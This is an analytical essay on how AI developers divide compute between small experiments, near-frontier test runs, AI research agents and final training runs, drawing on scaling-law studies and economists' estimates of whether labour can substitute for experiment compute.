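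Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. Capping total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of them, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states. He thinks his method overstates the effect of caps, since researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

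However, among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP required per innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, far faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which is 1.1 million GPU-hours, or 46 days on a thousand H100s.

Barnett's figures are good evidence that many useful ideas start in small experiments, but much weaker evidence that a program could do without its large ones. He counts only the runs that researchers published with a successful idea, not the failures or the later work that showed the idea still held in bigger models. His data also leave out the closed laboratories, which run the largest experiments. Finally, he gives the transformer the same weight as a minor change to the training schedule, so half of the innovations could account for far more or far less than half of the progress.

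### How a small run predicts a large one

Suppose a team is choosing between recipe A, which it knows well, and recipe B, which is new. It trains each recipe at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, and fits the loss curve from the introduction to the results. In this invented example, the floor of the curve is 1.7 for both recipes. If c is the compute of a run in units of 10²⁰ FLOP, the fitted curves are:

recipe A: loss = 1.7 + 1.00 × c^(−0.05)

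recipe B: loss = 1.7 + 1.05 × c^(−0.06)

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, recipe A | Loss, recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (measured) | 2.700 | 2.750 |
| 10²¹ (measured) | 2.591 | 2.615 |
| 10²² (measured) | 2.494 | 2.497 |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 2.408 | 2.394 |
| 10²⁵ (forecast) | 2.262 | 2.226 |

Recipe B does worse than recipe A in all three comparisons. At 10²⁰ FLOP, it needs 2.3 times as much compute to reach the same loss, so a team that ran only the smallest test would reject it. But B's curve is steeper, and the curves cross at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, just beyond the last measured point. To match a final run of B at 10²⁵ FLOP, A would need 3.8 times as much compute.

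The two ladders together used 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.2% of the final run's compute. If ladders always worked this well, experiments would take up very little of a developer's compute.

A small error at the top of the ladder becomes a large one in the forecast. Suppose an unlucky run or a badly chosen learning rate raises B's loss at 10²² FLOP by 0.02, or less than 1%. The fitted curve then predicts that B's advantage in the final run will be a factor of 1.2 instead of 3.8. A manager could reasonably decide that so small an advantage isn't worth the risk of an unfamiliar recipe.

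More repetitions would help, and so would a larger run. At 10²⁴ FLOP, recipe B is clearly ahead, and the team could measure this directly instead of extrapolating from a curve. That requires training both recipes at that near-frontier size, which takes 2.2 million GPU-hours, a fifth as many as the final run.

Teams extrapolate settings in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths, using only 5% of the usual amount of text per trial, and fitted a curve that gave the best learning rate for any size. This saves a great deal of compute because teams don't have to repeat the sweep on a large model, but it relies on another fitted curve, which can be wrong.

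In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used a ladder of fairly small models to work out how a developer should divide a growing training budget between a bigger model and more text, and they got the wrong answer. They recommended spending most of the increase on model size. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the text should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of Kaplan's models, parameters left out of the count, and a training setting that should have changed with model size.

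The older rule's mistake wasted little compute in small training runs. A formula from Gundlach and colleagues puts the waste at a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46 at 10²⁵. A developer who never trained anything above 10²⁰ FLOP would have had little reason to look for the mistake.

### Gains that grow with scale

When one recipe's curve is steeper than another's, the gain from switching recipes varies with compute, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function, f(C). A model trained with the new recipe on C/f(C) compute performs as well as one trained with the old recipe on C. If f is constant, a researcher can measure it once on a small model, but if f grows with C, that measurement will underestimate the gain for larger models.

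They tested this on the biggest change in the field's recent history. Before 2017, language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Transformers compare each token directly with the earlier ones. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, all on the same text, and tuned the learning rates separately. With a floor of 1.9, the fitted curves were:

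transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives the transformer an advantage of about 77-fold.

Most later improvements didn't behave like this. Removing four of the components that researchers had changed since 2017 made the transformer slightly worse at every size but hardly changed its slope. The measured components together gave less than a tenfold gain.

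The total gain over the LSTM is about 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues divide it into a factor of 352 for the move to transformers, 3.7 for Chinchilla scaling and 2.6 for everything whose gain stays constant. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, and the first two make up 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues had put the transformer's share at about 20%, or nearly two years of progress, though they noted that this could be too low. For the smallest models, Gundlach and colleagues find a gain of less than 100-fold from 2012 to 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year.

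Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows that efficiency rises more slowly when compute budgets don't grow. Its figures come from an earlier version of Gundlach's analysis, which ran to 2025 and is summarised in MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. With budgets growing as they did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold after 2017, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

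These results are suggestive, but they depend on an extreme extrapolation, because the experiments ended five orders of magnitude below the largest budgets in the analysis. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimate of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by steeper curves.

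If the analysis is even roughly right, it weakens the claim that experiments drive progress. Much of the progress credited to new ideas may have come from applying the same few ideas at larger scales. A very large training run would produce such gains without any new experiments.

But those gains exist only in comparison with an obsolete recipe. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, trained with more compute every year. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to the LSTM, but its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays the same, because they treat that advantage as a constant factor of two. A program that already uses transformers can't improve on its own recipe just by making the run larger, so it needs research to find a better recipe.

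The constant factor of two may come from studying models that are too small. Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain from a mixture of experts at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

Steeper curves also make it harder to recognise a good idea. If its advantage is small at the sizes most researchers have the compute to test, they may abandon it before anyone tries it at a size where the advantage would be large. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

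### Where small experiments mislead

Small experiments most often study training data, and this is also where their reliability has been tested most directly. For *DataDecide* (2025), researchers at Ai2 trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They then checked how accurately the small models' results predicted which collections would be best for the largest models. Predicting the best collections for the benchmarks MMLU and ARC, which consist of exam-style questions, took much less compute than for HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. For SocialIQA, which covers social situations, prediction was difficult at every size.

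A team can therefore choose between datasets using little compute if it cares about the skills that the predictable benchmarks measure. However, the largest models in *DataDecide* had a billion parameters and trained on at most 100 billion tokens, so each took no more than 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 17,000 times larger.

The best training data may also change with scale. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully filtered text. Large models can learn from more text and may do better with a bigger, messier collection, because strict filtering leaves so little that they have to train on it many times. Forethought mentions a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Patel and Han saw a possible case of this. In their small runs, the Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, code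 and legal opinions, did worse than a much smaller collection of ordinary web pages. They expect the Pile to do better than the web pages in larger runs.

Poorly chosen settings can make a good method look bad. Researchers long believed that SGD, an older rule for adjusting parameters, was far worse than the newer Adam for training transformers. A later study found only a small gap with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues, however, could hardly get SGD to work in transformers with large batches. They also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might change their main result.

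Testing changes one at a time also leads a team to overestimate their combined gain, because the gains overlap. Multiplying Gundlach and colleagues' separate measurements predicts a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the advantage was 7.9-fold when they tested all the changes together. Patel and Han's separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold multiply to 44-fold, but the newest recipe on the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe on the oldest data. A team therefore has to test the complete recipe as well as its parts.

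Small models are probably least useful for experiments on reinforcement learning, although the evidence is thin. A model learns from its successes, so it has to solve some of the problems before training can work. Forethought reports several studies in which small models stopped improving at a far lower level than large ones, but knows of no measurement that relates the gain to compute as neatly as in pre-training. Epoch AI cites work by Khatri and colleagues in which changes to the reinforcement learning method altered the slope of the training curve. Methods that look equal in a short run may therefore perform differently in a long one.

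Some methods would have seemed pointless in small models. Epoch AI thinks that training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, even though people could have had the idea then. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5, has said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory that relied on small tests would keep some of these changes and discover during the final run that they don't work.

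### The case for cheap experiments

The transformer is the best argument against this emphasis on size. It is the clearest example of a gain that grows with scale, yet its inventors trained all the models in their paper on a single machine with eight chips. They could tell the idea was good without seeing the 352-fold advantage. Epoch AI reads Gundlach's curves as showing that the transformer is already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 can do in a few seconds.

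An idea can therefore be most valuable in large models and still be easy to spot in small ones. In 2017, small models couldn't show how much the transformer's advantage would grow with size, so they couldn't show how much money it made sense to spend on transformers. A company can find that out in stages, by training a somewhat larger model each time the last one does well.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that scale is important. His team sorted past advances by whether they help at every size or mainly in large models. Three advances that help at every size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain in a model with 165 million parameters. He estimates that the transformer gives a gain of 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale, and he attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to advances that help mainly in large models. The 99% is a rough judgement because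 his classification relies heavily on published work rather than on tests at several sizes.

Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development. Davidson notes that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though only a few runs worldwide are truly at the frontier. Josephson grants much of this, but replies that the leading laboratories now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running for a month yield about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is 1,600 times what the transformer paper used but less than 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

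This seems the most plausible account of how laboratories find better recipes. They need many experiments far larger than a university could run, but they don't need to repeat the final run for every idea. This account also fits the earlier finding that a few large runs use most of the experiment compute.

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of what a developer can do with limited compute. US export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a less powerful version of the H100. Meta used 30.8 million H100 hours, about 11 times as many, for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson credits DeepSeek's efficiency to three methods: a mixture of experts, a more compact way of storing information about earlier text, and arithmetic with fewer digits where precision matters less.

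The DeepSeek case shows that a developer with fewer chips can produce a better recipe than one with more. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations for the model and found that DeepSeek had developed 5 of them itself. But Josephson judges that the most valuable of its methods work best at scale, so DeepSeek still needed enough compute to find that out. Its final run alone used about 60,000 times as much compute as the transformer paper. The 2.8 million hours for that run exclude the experiments behind the recipe, which would have taken about seven times as much compute as the run if DeepSeek divided its compute as Z.ai did.

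### Which questions need a near-frontier run

How large an experiment must be depends on what the team wants to know. Questions about speed take the least compute. If a new implementation performs the same mathematics, a few training steps will show that it works, though testing it across a whole cluster may take thousands of chips for an hour.

| Question | Experiment that can answer it |
|---|---|
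| Is a new implementation faster? | A few training steps, on as many chips as the final run will use |
| Does a new component help, if its gain is constant? | One small ablation with well-tuned settings, repeated at a second size |
| Which learning rate suits the final model? | Small sweeps at several sizes, extrapolated |
| Which collection of text is better? | A ladder, and only for skills that small models can predict |
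| Does a new architecture have a steeper curve? | A ladder with a top rung close to the final run |
| Does a reinforcement learning method keep working? | Long runs on a model that can already solve some of the problems |
| Does the complete recipe train without faults? | A derisking run on much of the cluster |

Only the work in the last three rows regularly requires near-frontier experiments, though the work in the fourth row sometimes does. A program could move the work in the first three rows to a small part of its chips and lose very little, but this would free very little compute because these experiments already use so little.

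A researcher can't use the table to predict whether a new component's gain will stay constant as models grow. She has to test the component at several sizes, and the result becomes more reliable as the largest test gets closer to the size of the final run. Small experiments are therefore useful for rejecting ideas that fail at every size and for choosing which of the rest to test with more compute. They are a poor way to choose between two strong recipes, because a small difference in slope can determine which one is better in the final run.

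A larger final run makes that decision more valuable and harder to get right. In the invented example, recipe A would need 3.8 times as much compute to match recipe B's run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²⁷ FLOP it would need 9.5 times as much, but predicting that result from a ladder that stopped at 10²² would mean extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. A test at a tenth of the final run's size would also take a hundred times as much compute as before, or 10²⁶ FLOP. If a program pooled its chips for one enormous run and kept its experiments at their old size, it would depend more on its forecasts, and those forecasts would be less reliable.

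## Whether researchers or AI agents can replace experiments

A program that moved chips from experiments to a larger final run could try to make up for the lost experiments with better research. Good researchers discard weak ideas before testing them, find smaller tests that answer the same question, and stop failing runs early. AI agents might do the same in far greater numbers. People who worry about a giant run assume that these compute savings are too small to matter. The first economists to estimate the savings from developers' data got two opposite answers.

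### Substitutes and complements

A company that digs ditches can hire many people with shovels or a few with excavators, so when wages rise it hires more machines and fewer people. A taxi company can't do this, because every car needs a driver. The elasticity of substitution measures this difference as the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to machine hire and the ditch company responds by using 2% more machine-hours per worker, its elasticity is 2. The taxi company's elasticity is close to 0.

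If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output no matter how much of the other the company buys.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this idea to AI research. They wanted to know whether AI systems that improve AI could speed up progress without more chips, but the same elasticity matters to a program that is thinking of cutting its experiments. In their model, algorithmic efficiency improves each year by

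improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the current level of efficiency, F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects whether ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises, and λ allows for teams that duplicate each other's work. Research effort comes from compute (K) and labour (L):

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

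The table below applies the formula to an invented developer that gives both inputs equal weight and starts with a research effort of 1.

| Elasticity | Effort after a cut in experiment compute to a tenth | Labour needed to make up for the cut | Effort with ten times the labour and no cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.46 | 2.5 times as much | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 times as much | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | No amount is enough | 1.8 |
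| 0 | 0.10 | No amount is enough | 1.0 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 2.5, any laboratory could replace all its experiments by having about three times the staff, which is hard to believe. The formula is a rough guide at best when one input changes this much. Still, the labour needed to make up for cutting experiment compute to a tenth is a convenient way to compare estimates that economists report in different forms.

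### Two ways to count experiments

Whitfill and Wu tried two versions of the model. In the first, K is raw experiment compute, so a GPU-hour of experiments is equally useful whatever the size of the final run. In the second, they replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments that a developer can run:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Their "research compute" is compute for experiments, and their "training compute" is compute for final training runs. The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Suppose a developer has as much compute for experiments as for training. If it has to test every idea at full size, it can run one experiment, and x is 1. If experiments at a thousandth of the size give reliable results, it can run 1,000 of them, and x is 1,000.

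In this second version, a giant run hurts research in two ways, by leaving less compute for experiments and by making each near-frontier experiment larger. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute uses 90 for experiments and 10 for its final run. If x is 1,000, it can run 9,000 near-frontier experiments. If it switches to an even split, its experiment compute falls by 44%, but the number of near-frontier experiments falls by 89%, to 1,000, because each one also has to be five times as large.

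Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, which simplifies the statistics because the value of a constant x doesn't affect the estimated elasticity. But as the previous section showed, how far results carry over depends on what the researcher is testing, so no single x fits all experiments. Talent can also change x. A researcher who designs a better scaling ladder raises it, so some of the substitution that Whitfill and Wu want to measure happens through changes in x, which their assumption rules out.

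### The same data, opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 firm-years (each is one company in one year). For each firm-year, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price per unit of compute, and the compute used for training and research.

They then used a regression, which finds the line that best fits the data, to see how companies responded as wages rose relative to the price of compute:

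ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The second version adds a term for the size of training runs, (1 − σ) × ln(training compute). Both versions allow for lasting differences between the companies.

The first version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so Whitfill and Wu read it as a sign of strong complements. Under the first estimate, a developer could make up for a large cut in experiments with a few times the staff, but under the second, extra staff wouldn't make up for any of the cut.

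A hypothetical company shows how this can happen. Its staff and wages stay the same between two years, while the price of compute falls to a quarter of what it was. The company responds by using 36 times as much compute for both training and research.

In the first version, compute has become four times cheaper relative to labour, and the company uses 36 times as much of it per researcher. Since 4^2.58 is about 36, the elasticity is 2.58, which suggests that the company is very willing to use compute in place of people.

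In the second version, each near-frontier experiment needs 36 times as much compute as before, but a unit of compute costs a quarter as much, so each experiment costs nine times as much. The company still runs just as many of these experiments per researcher, so the elasticity is 0.

The disagreement is about whether developers were buying raw compute or near-frontier experiments. Raw compute became much cheaper and developers bought much more of it, while near-frontier experiments became much more expensive and developers kept paying for them.

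### How much the estimates can bear

The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They applied OpenAI's reported 1:3 ratio of research to training compute in 2024 to all four companies in every year.

The second version depends heavily on this assumption. If research compute is always a third of training compute, then E is always x/3. Whitfill and Wu assumed that developers kept running the same number of near-frontier experiments as the price rose, but nobody observed this. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

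Both estimates would stay the same if the ratio of experiment compute to training compute had been constant across companies and years, even at the roughly 9 to 1 that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI. They would change if the ratio shifted over time. Suppose the invented company's training runs grew 36-fold while its research compute grew only 12-fold. It would then run a third as many near-frontier experiments per researcher at nine times the price. The first elasticity would fall from 2.58 to about 1.8 and the second would rise from 0 to 0.5, so they would still disagree, but by much less.

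The ratio can change quickly, as it probably did in 2025, when OpenAI's largest final run seems to have shrunk. The data don't cover that year, but there is no reason to think the ratio was perfectly steady over the previous decade.

Whitfill and Wu also reran the regressions with different samples and measures.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
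| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar in all cases, which overstates the similarity. With the alternative measure of compute prices, the first elasticity falls below the dividing line of 1, to 0.89, although the margin of error includes 1. The estimates in the last column look more stable, but they all rely on the 1:3 ratio.

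If researchers become better at using chips, companies will pay them more and also give them more chips, which will look like substitution in the regression. For the last row, Whitfill and Wu therefore isolated the effect of prices using local wages, which affect what a company must pay but probably not how its research works.

Other inputs are rough too. The staff figures include people in operations and product teams. The wage data are good for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years as a non-profit, but many of the other wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

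Whitfill and Wu mention one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimated effect of prices, but the estimate changed enormously. This test is weaker than it looks because they calculated research compute from training compute, so any error in the training figures appears on both sides of the equation and pushes the estimated elasticity down.

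Each version probably describes part of the work. Raw compute is a fair measure for experiments that can stay the same size as the final run grows, and the number of near-frontier experiments is a better measure for those that must grow with it. A program could therefore replace some experiments with careful thought and still have no substitute for the near-frontier ones.

### Did larger runs slow progress?

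In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues from history that near-frontier experiments are not a real bottleneck on algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

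The growth rates fit his account. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates held for a decade, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run would fall by a factor of roughly 7 to 60.

However, a developer runs experiments on its own chips, not the world's, and each leading developer's budget grew along with its training runs. Suppose a company spends $1 million training one model and, some years later, $100 million training another. It can run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the size of the final run both times if it raises its spending on them from $500,000 to $50 million. Near-frontier experiments could therefore have been essential all along, with the leading companies increasing their spending to keep running them.

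This reply explains why progress continued, but it implies that, even as companies shared fewer of their results, the experiments of a few leading companies mattered much more than the industry's total, which fell.

Defenders of the objection can answer that the largest runs also outgrew each developer's own compute. That may be true, but it's hard to check. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took only about 8% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which leaves room for many experiments, but nobody has published comparable figures for earlier years. The history rules out the idea that progress depends on the world's total number of near-frontier experiments, but not the idea that it depends on the number a leading developer can run.

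One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity and gave both inputs equal weight, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make progress at most about six times as fast as today on the same chips. Davidson finds this limit implausibly low because such researchers could run smaller tests, improve every part of the software and have much better ideas, whereas manufacturing offers few similar opportunities. He also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

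He also points out that economists usually find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because companies take time to reorganise around whatever is plentiful. If one route to better AI needs too much compute, researchers can switch to another.

His best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, the ceiling is about 32 times today's speed, and at 1 there is no ceiling. He thinks compute bottlenecks are overrated, but even with his estimates, the formula above implies that a program that cut its experiments to a tenth would need between 10 and about 80 times as much research labour to compensate. No government could hire that many good AI researchers, so AI agents would have to supply most of the labour, if the substitution is possible at all.

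### What budgets imply

Another approach is to look at how companies divide their money. A company that spends sensibly will buy compute until another dollar of compute adds no more to research than another dollar of salaries. Compute's share of the research budget then equals the compute elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. Applying this elasticity to large changes requires assuming a value for the elasticity of substitution, which is a different quantity.

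Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, started from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a 59% share. The share rose to about 75% when they counted only research staff, included their equity and used a broader definition of R&D. They settled on 67%. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, an increase in research labour alone has only a third of the effect of the same increase in both inputs.

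Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, reached a much lower figure of 0.20. They also assumed an elasticity of substitution of 1, but used the accounts of US research and development organisations, where pay makes up about 80% of the value produced. In support, they note that computing power doubled about every two years while AI papers and patents doubled every ten, which is roughly the five-to-one ratio expected with a compute elasticity of 0.20.

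A program that cut its experiments to a tenth could make up for it with 1.8 times the labour if the compute elasticity is 0.20, but would need 100 times the labour if the elasticity is two-thirds.

For a frontier developer, the higher figure is more believable. Many American research organisations have never trained a large model, so their payrolls are a poor guide to OpenAI's budget. The five-to-one ratio is also weak evidence, because Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI research used a constant fraction of the country's computing power, though they acknowledge that this fraction probably grew. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

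Compute's share may be even higher than 0.67. Using Epoch AI's figure of $4.5 billion for all experiments instead of $1 billion, with the same $700 million in salaries, gives a share of 0.87. Labour would then have to grow more than a millionfold to make up for cutting compute to a tenth, which mostly shows that the formula shouldn't be extrapolated that far.

These shares also reflect the value of experiments only if companies budget well. If a laboratory buys too many chips to please investors, its budget will overstate that value.

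### AI agents need chips too

Replacing experiments with human researchers frees chips, but replacing them with AI agents uses some of those chips up again. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of agents that a developer can run is

agents = algorithmic efficiency × inference compute / compute needed per agent

A program would therefore have to divide its chips between three uses, the final run, experiments and agents.

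The third share is growing fast from a low base. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but OpenAI did not give the actual percentage. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of its R&D budget any developer spends on inference.

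Agents could justify the chips they use by choosing better experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models, made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time. That is progress, but a win rate doesn't show how much better the decisions were. If agents took 30% of the chips that used to run experiments, the remaining experiments would have to be 43% more useful on average to make up for the loss.

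Agents can also save compute directly. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found ways to cut the training time of a large language model by 1%. On a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1% cut saves roughly 110,000 GPU-hours, enough to train about 800 of the billion-parameter models in the introduction's example.

But agents also generate demand for experiments. An agent may write the code for a new ablation in minutes, and a thousand agents can propose a thousand ablations in a morning, but each billion-parameter model still takes 17 hours to train on eight chips. If the number of chips stays the same, most proposals will wait in a queue, and more agents will help only if they pick better experiments from it. Ho and Whitfill observe that even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, and some experiments depend on the results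 of earlier ones.

Better algorithms may make this imbalance worse. When efficiency doubles, a developer can run twice as many agents on the same chips. Davidson argues that it can also run twice as many experiments, since training a model of a given capability now takes half the compute. That helps if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability. It doesn't help if experiments have to grow with the final run, because the final model also becomes more capable and the ratio of research compute to training compute stays the same. In that case, the developer could run many more agents, but near-frontier experiments would still be scarce.

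The most recent model of automated research, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves this problem out. Tadepalli asks when AI agents could keep accelerating AI progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He finds that AI has to learn to do a growing share of research tasks, and that the work agents do per chip has to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, though he stresses that this figure is not a probability.

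In his model, "compute" means only the inference compute that runs the agents. He says that experiments and training could also be bottlenecks, but leaves how to divide chips among inference, experiments and training to future research. His results therefore concern whether AI labour can replace human labour. If agents also need experiments to test their ideas, some of the cases in his 49% would stall for lack of chips.

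Tadepalli also finds that uncertainty about the elasticity of substitution accounts for only about 2% of the total uncertainty in his result. But his elasticity is between different research tasks, and so between human and AI labour. It doesn't measure how easily either kind of labour can replace an experiment, so his finding doesn't show that the dispute is unimportant.

### Better measurements

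Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They question the quality of the data and say it is also unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute, the point on which the two versions of the model differ.

They suggest three ways to find out. The most direct is for a developer to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare how much progress they make. Random assignment matters because chips look more productive than they are when the strongest teams get the most of them. This experiment would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour, but its results would apply to people only if agents and researchers use experiments in similar ways.

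The easiest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Doubling only one should add nothing if researchers and compute are perfect complements, but should help considerably if they are substitutes.

But doubling an input is too small a change to distinguish between the plausible elasticities. In the formula above, with equal weights, doubling one input raises research effort by 47% if the elasticity is 2.5 and by 33% if it is 0.5. No manager can estimate effort precisely enough to tell these apart. A tenfold increase in one input would raise effort 4.6-fold in the first case and 1.8-fold in the second, a difference that a manager might notice. The survey should therefore ask about tenfold changes, and a randomised trial would need similarly large differences between teams.

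Ho and Whitfill also want randomly assigned compute budgets and scaling experiments that test whether algorithms found in small runs work in large ones. They point out that testing this at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run. Only a few developers have that much, and they would have to take it from their own products or research.

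## What the best split depends on

Moving a GPU-hour from the final training run to experiments makes the run smaller but may improve its recipe. The best split is the point at which one more GPU-hour would help equally in either place. A simple model illustrates what shifts that point. It is too crude to calculate the best split for a particular program, but it shows how uneven a split the evidence could justify.

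### One budget and one run

A program has a compute budget of 1. It spends a share s on experiments and the remaining 1 − s on one final run. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows as s to the power r, where r is the return to experiments. If r is 1, doubling the experiments doubles efficiency. If r is 0.5, doubling them raises efficiency by 41%, and if r is 2, efficiency quadruples. Then

effective compute = s^r × (1 − s)

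Moving a small amount of compute, d, into experiments raises efficiency by a fraction r × d/s and shrinks the run by a fraction d/(1 − s). At the best split these two fractions are equal, so r/s = 1/(1 − s), which gives

s = r/(1 + r)

In other words, the program should spend r units on experiments for every unit it spends on the final run.

| Return r | Best experiment share | Effective compute at the best split | With 10% on experiments | With 90% on experiments |
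|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.385 | 0.285 (74% of the best) | 0.095 (25%) |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.09 (36%) | 0.09 (36%) |
| 2 | 67% | 0.148 | 0.009 (6%) | 0.081 (55%) |

Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because changing r also changes the units of efficiency.

At r = 1, giving 10% of compute to experiments and 90% to the final run yields 0.09, against 0.25 for an even split. A program with only 60% as many chips could reach 0.09 by dividing them evenly (0.3 × 0.3), so the bad split is equivalent to losing 40% of the chips. Small mistakes make little difference, since a 40:60 split still yields 0.24.

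Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the nearest published version of this rule in an appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. In their model, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute, where λ measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β corresponds to r. They note that a simple Cobb-Douglas model would give an experiment share of λ/β times the training share, but that this does not formally follow from their own model without further assumptions.

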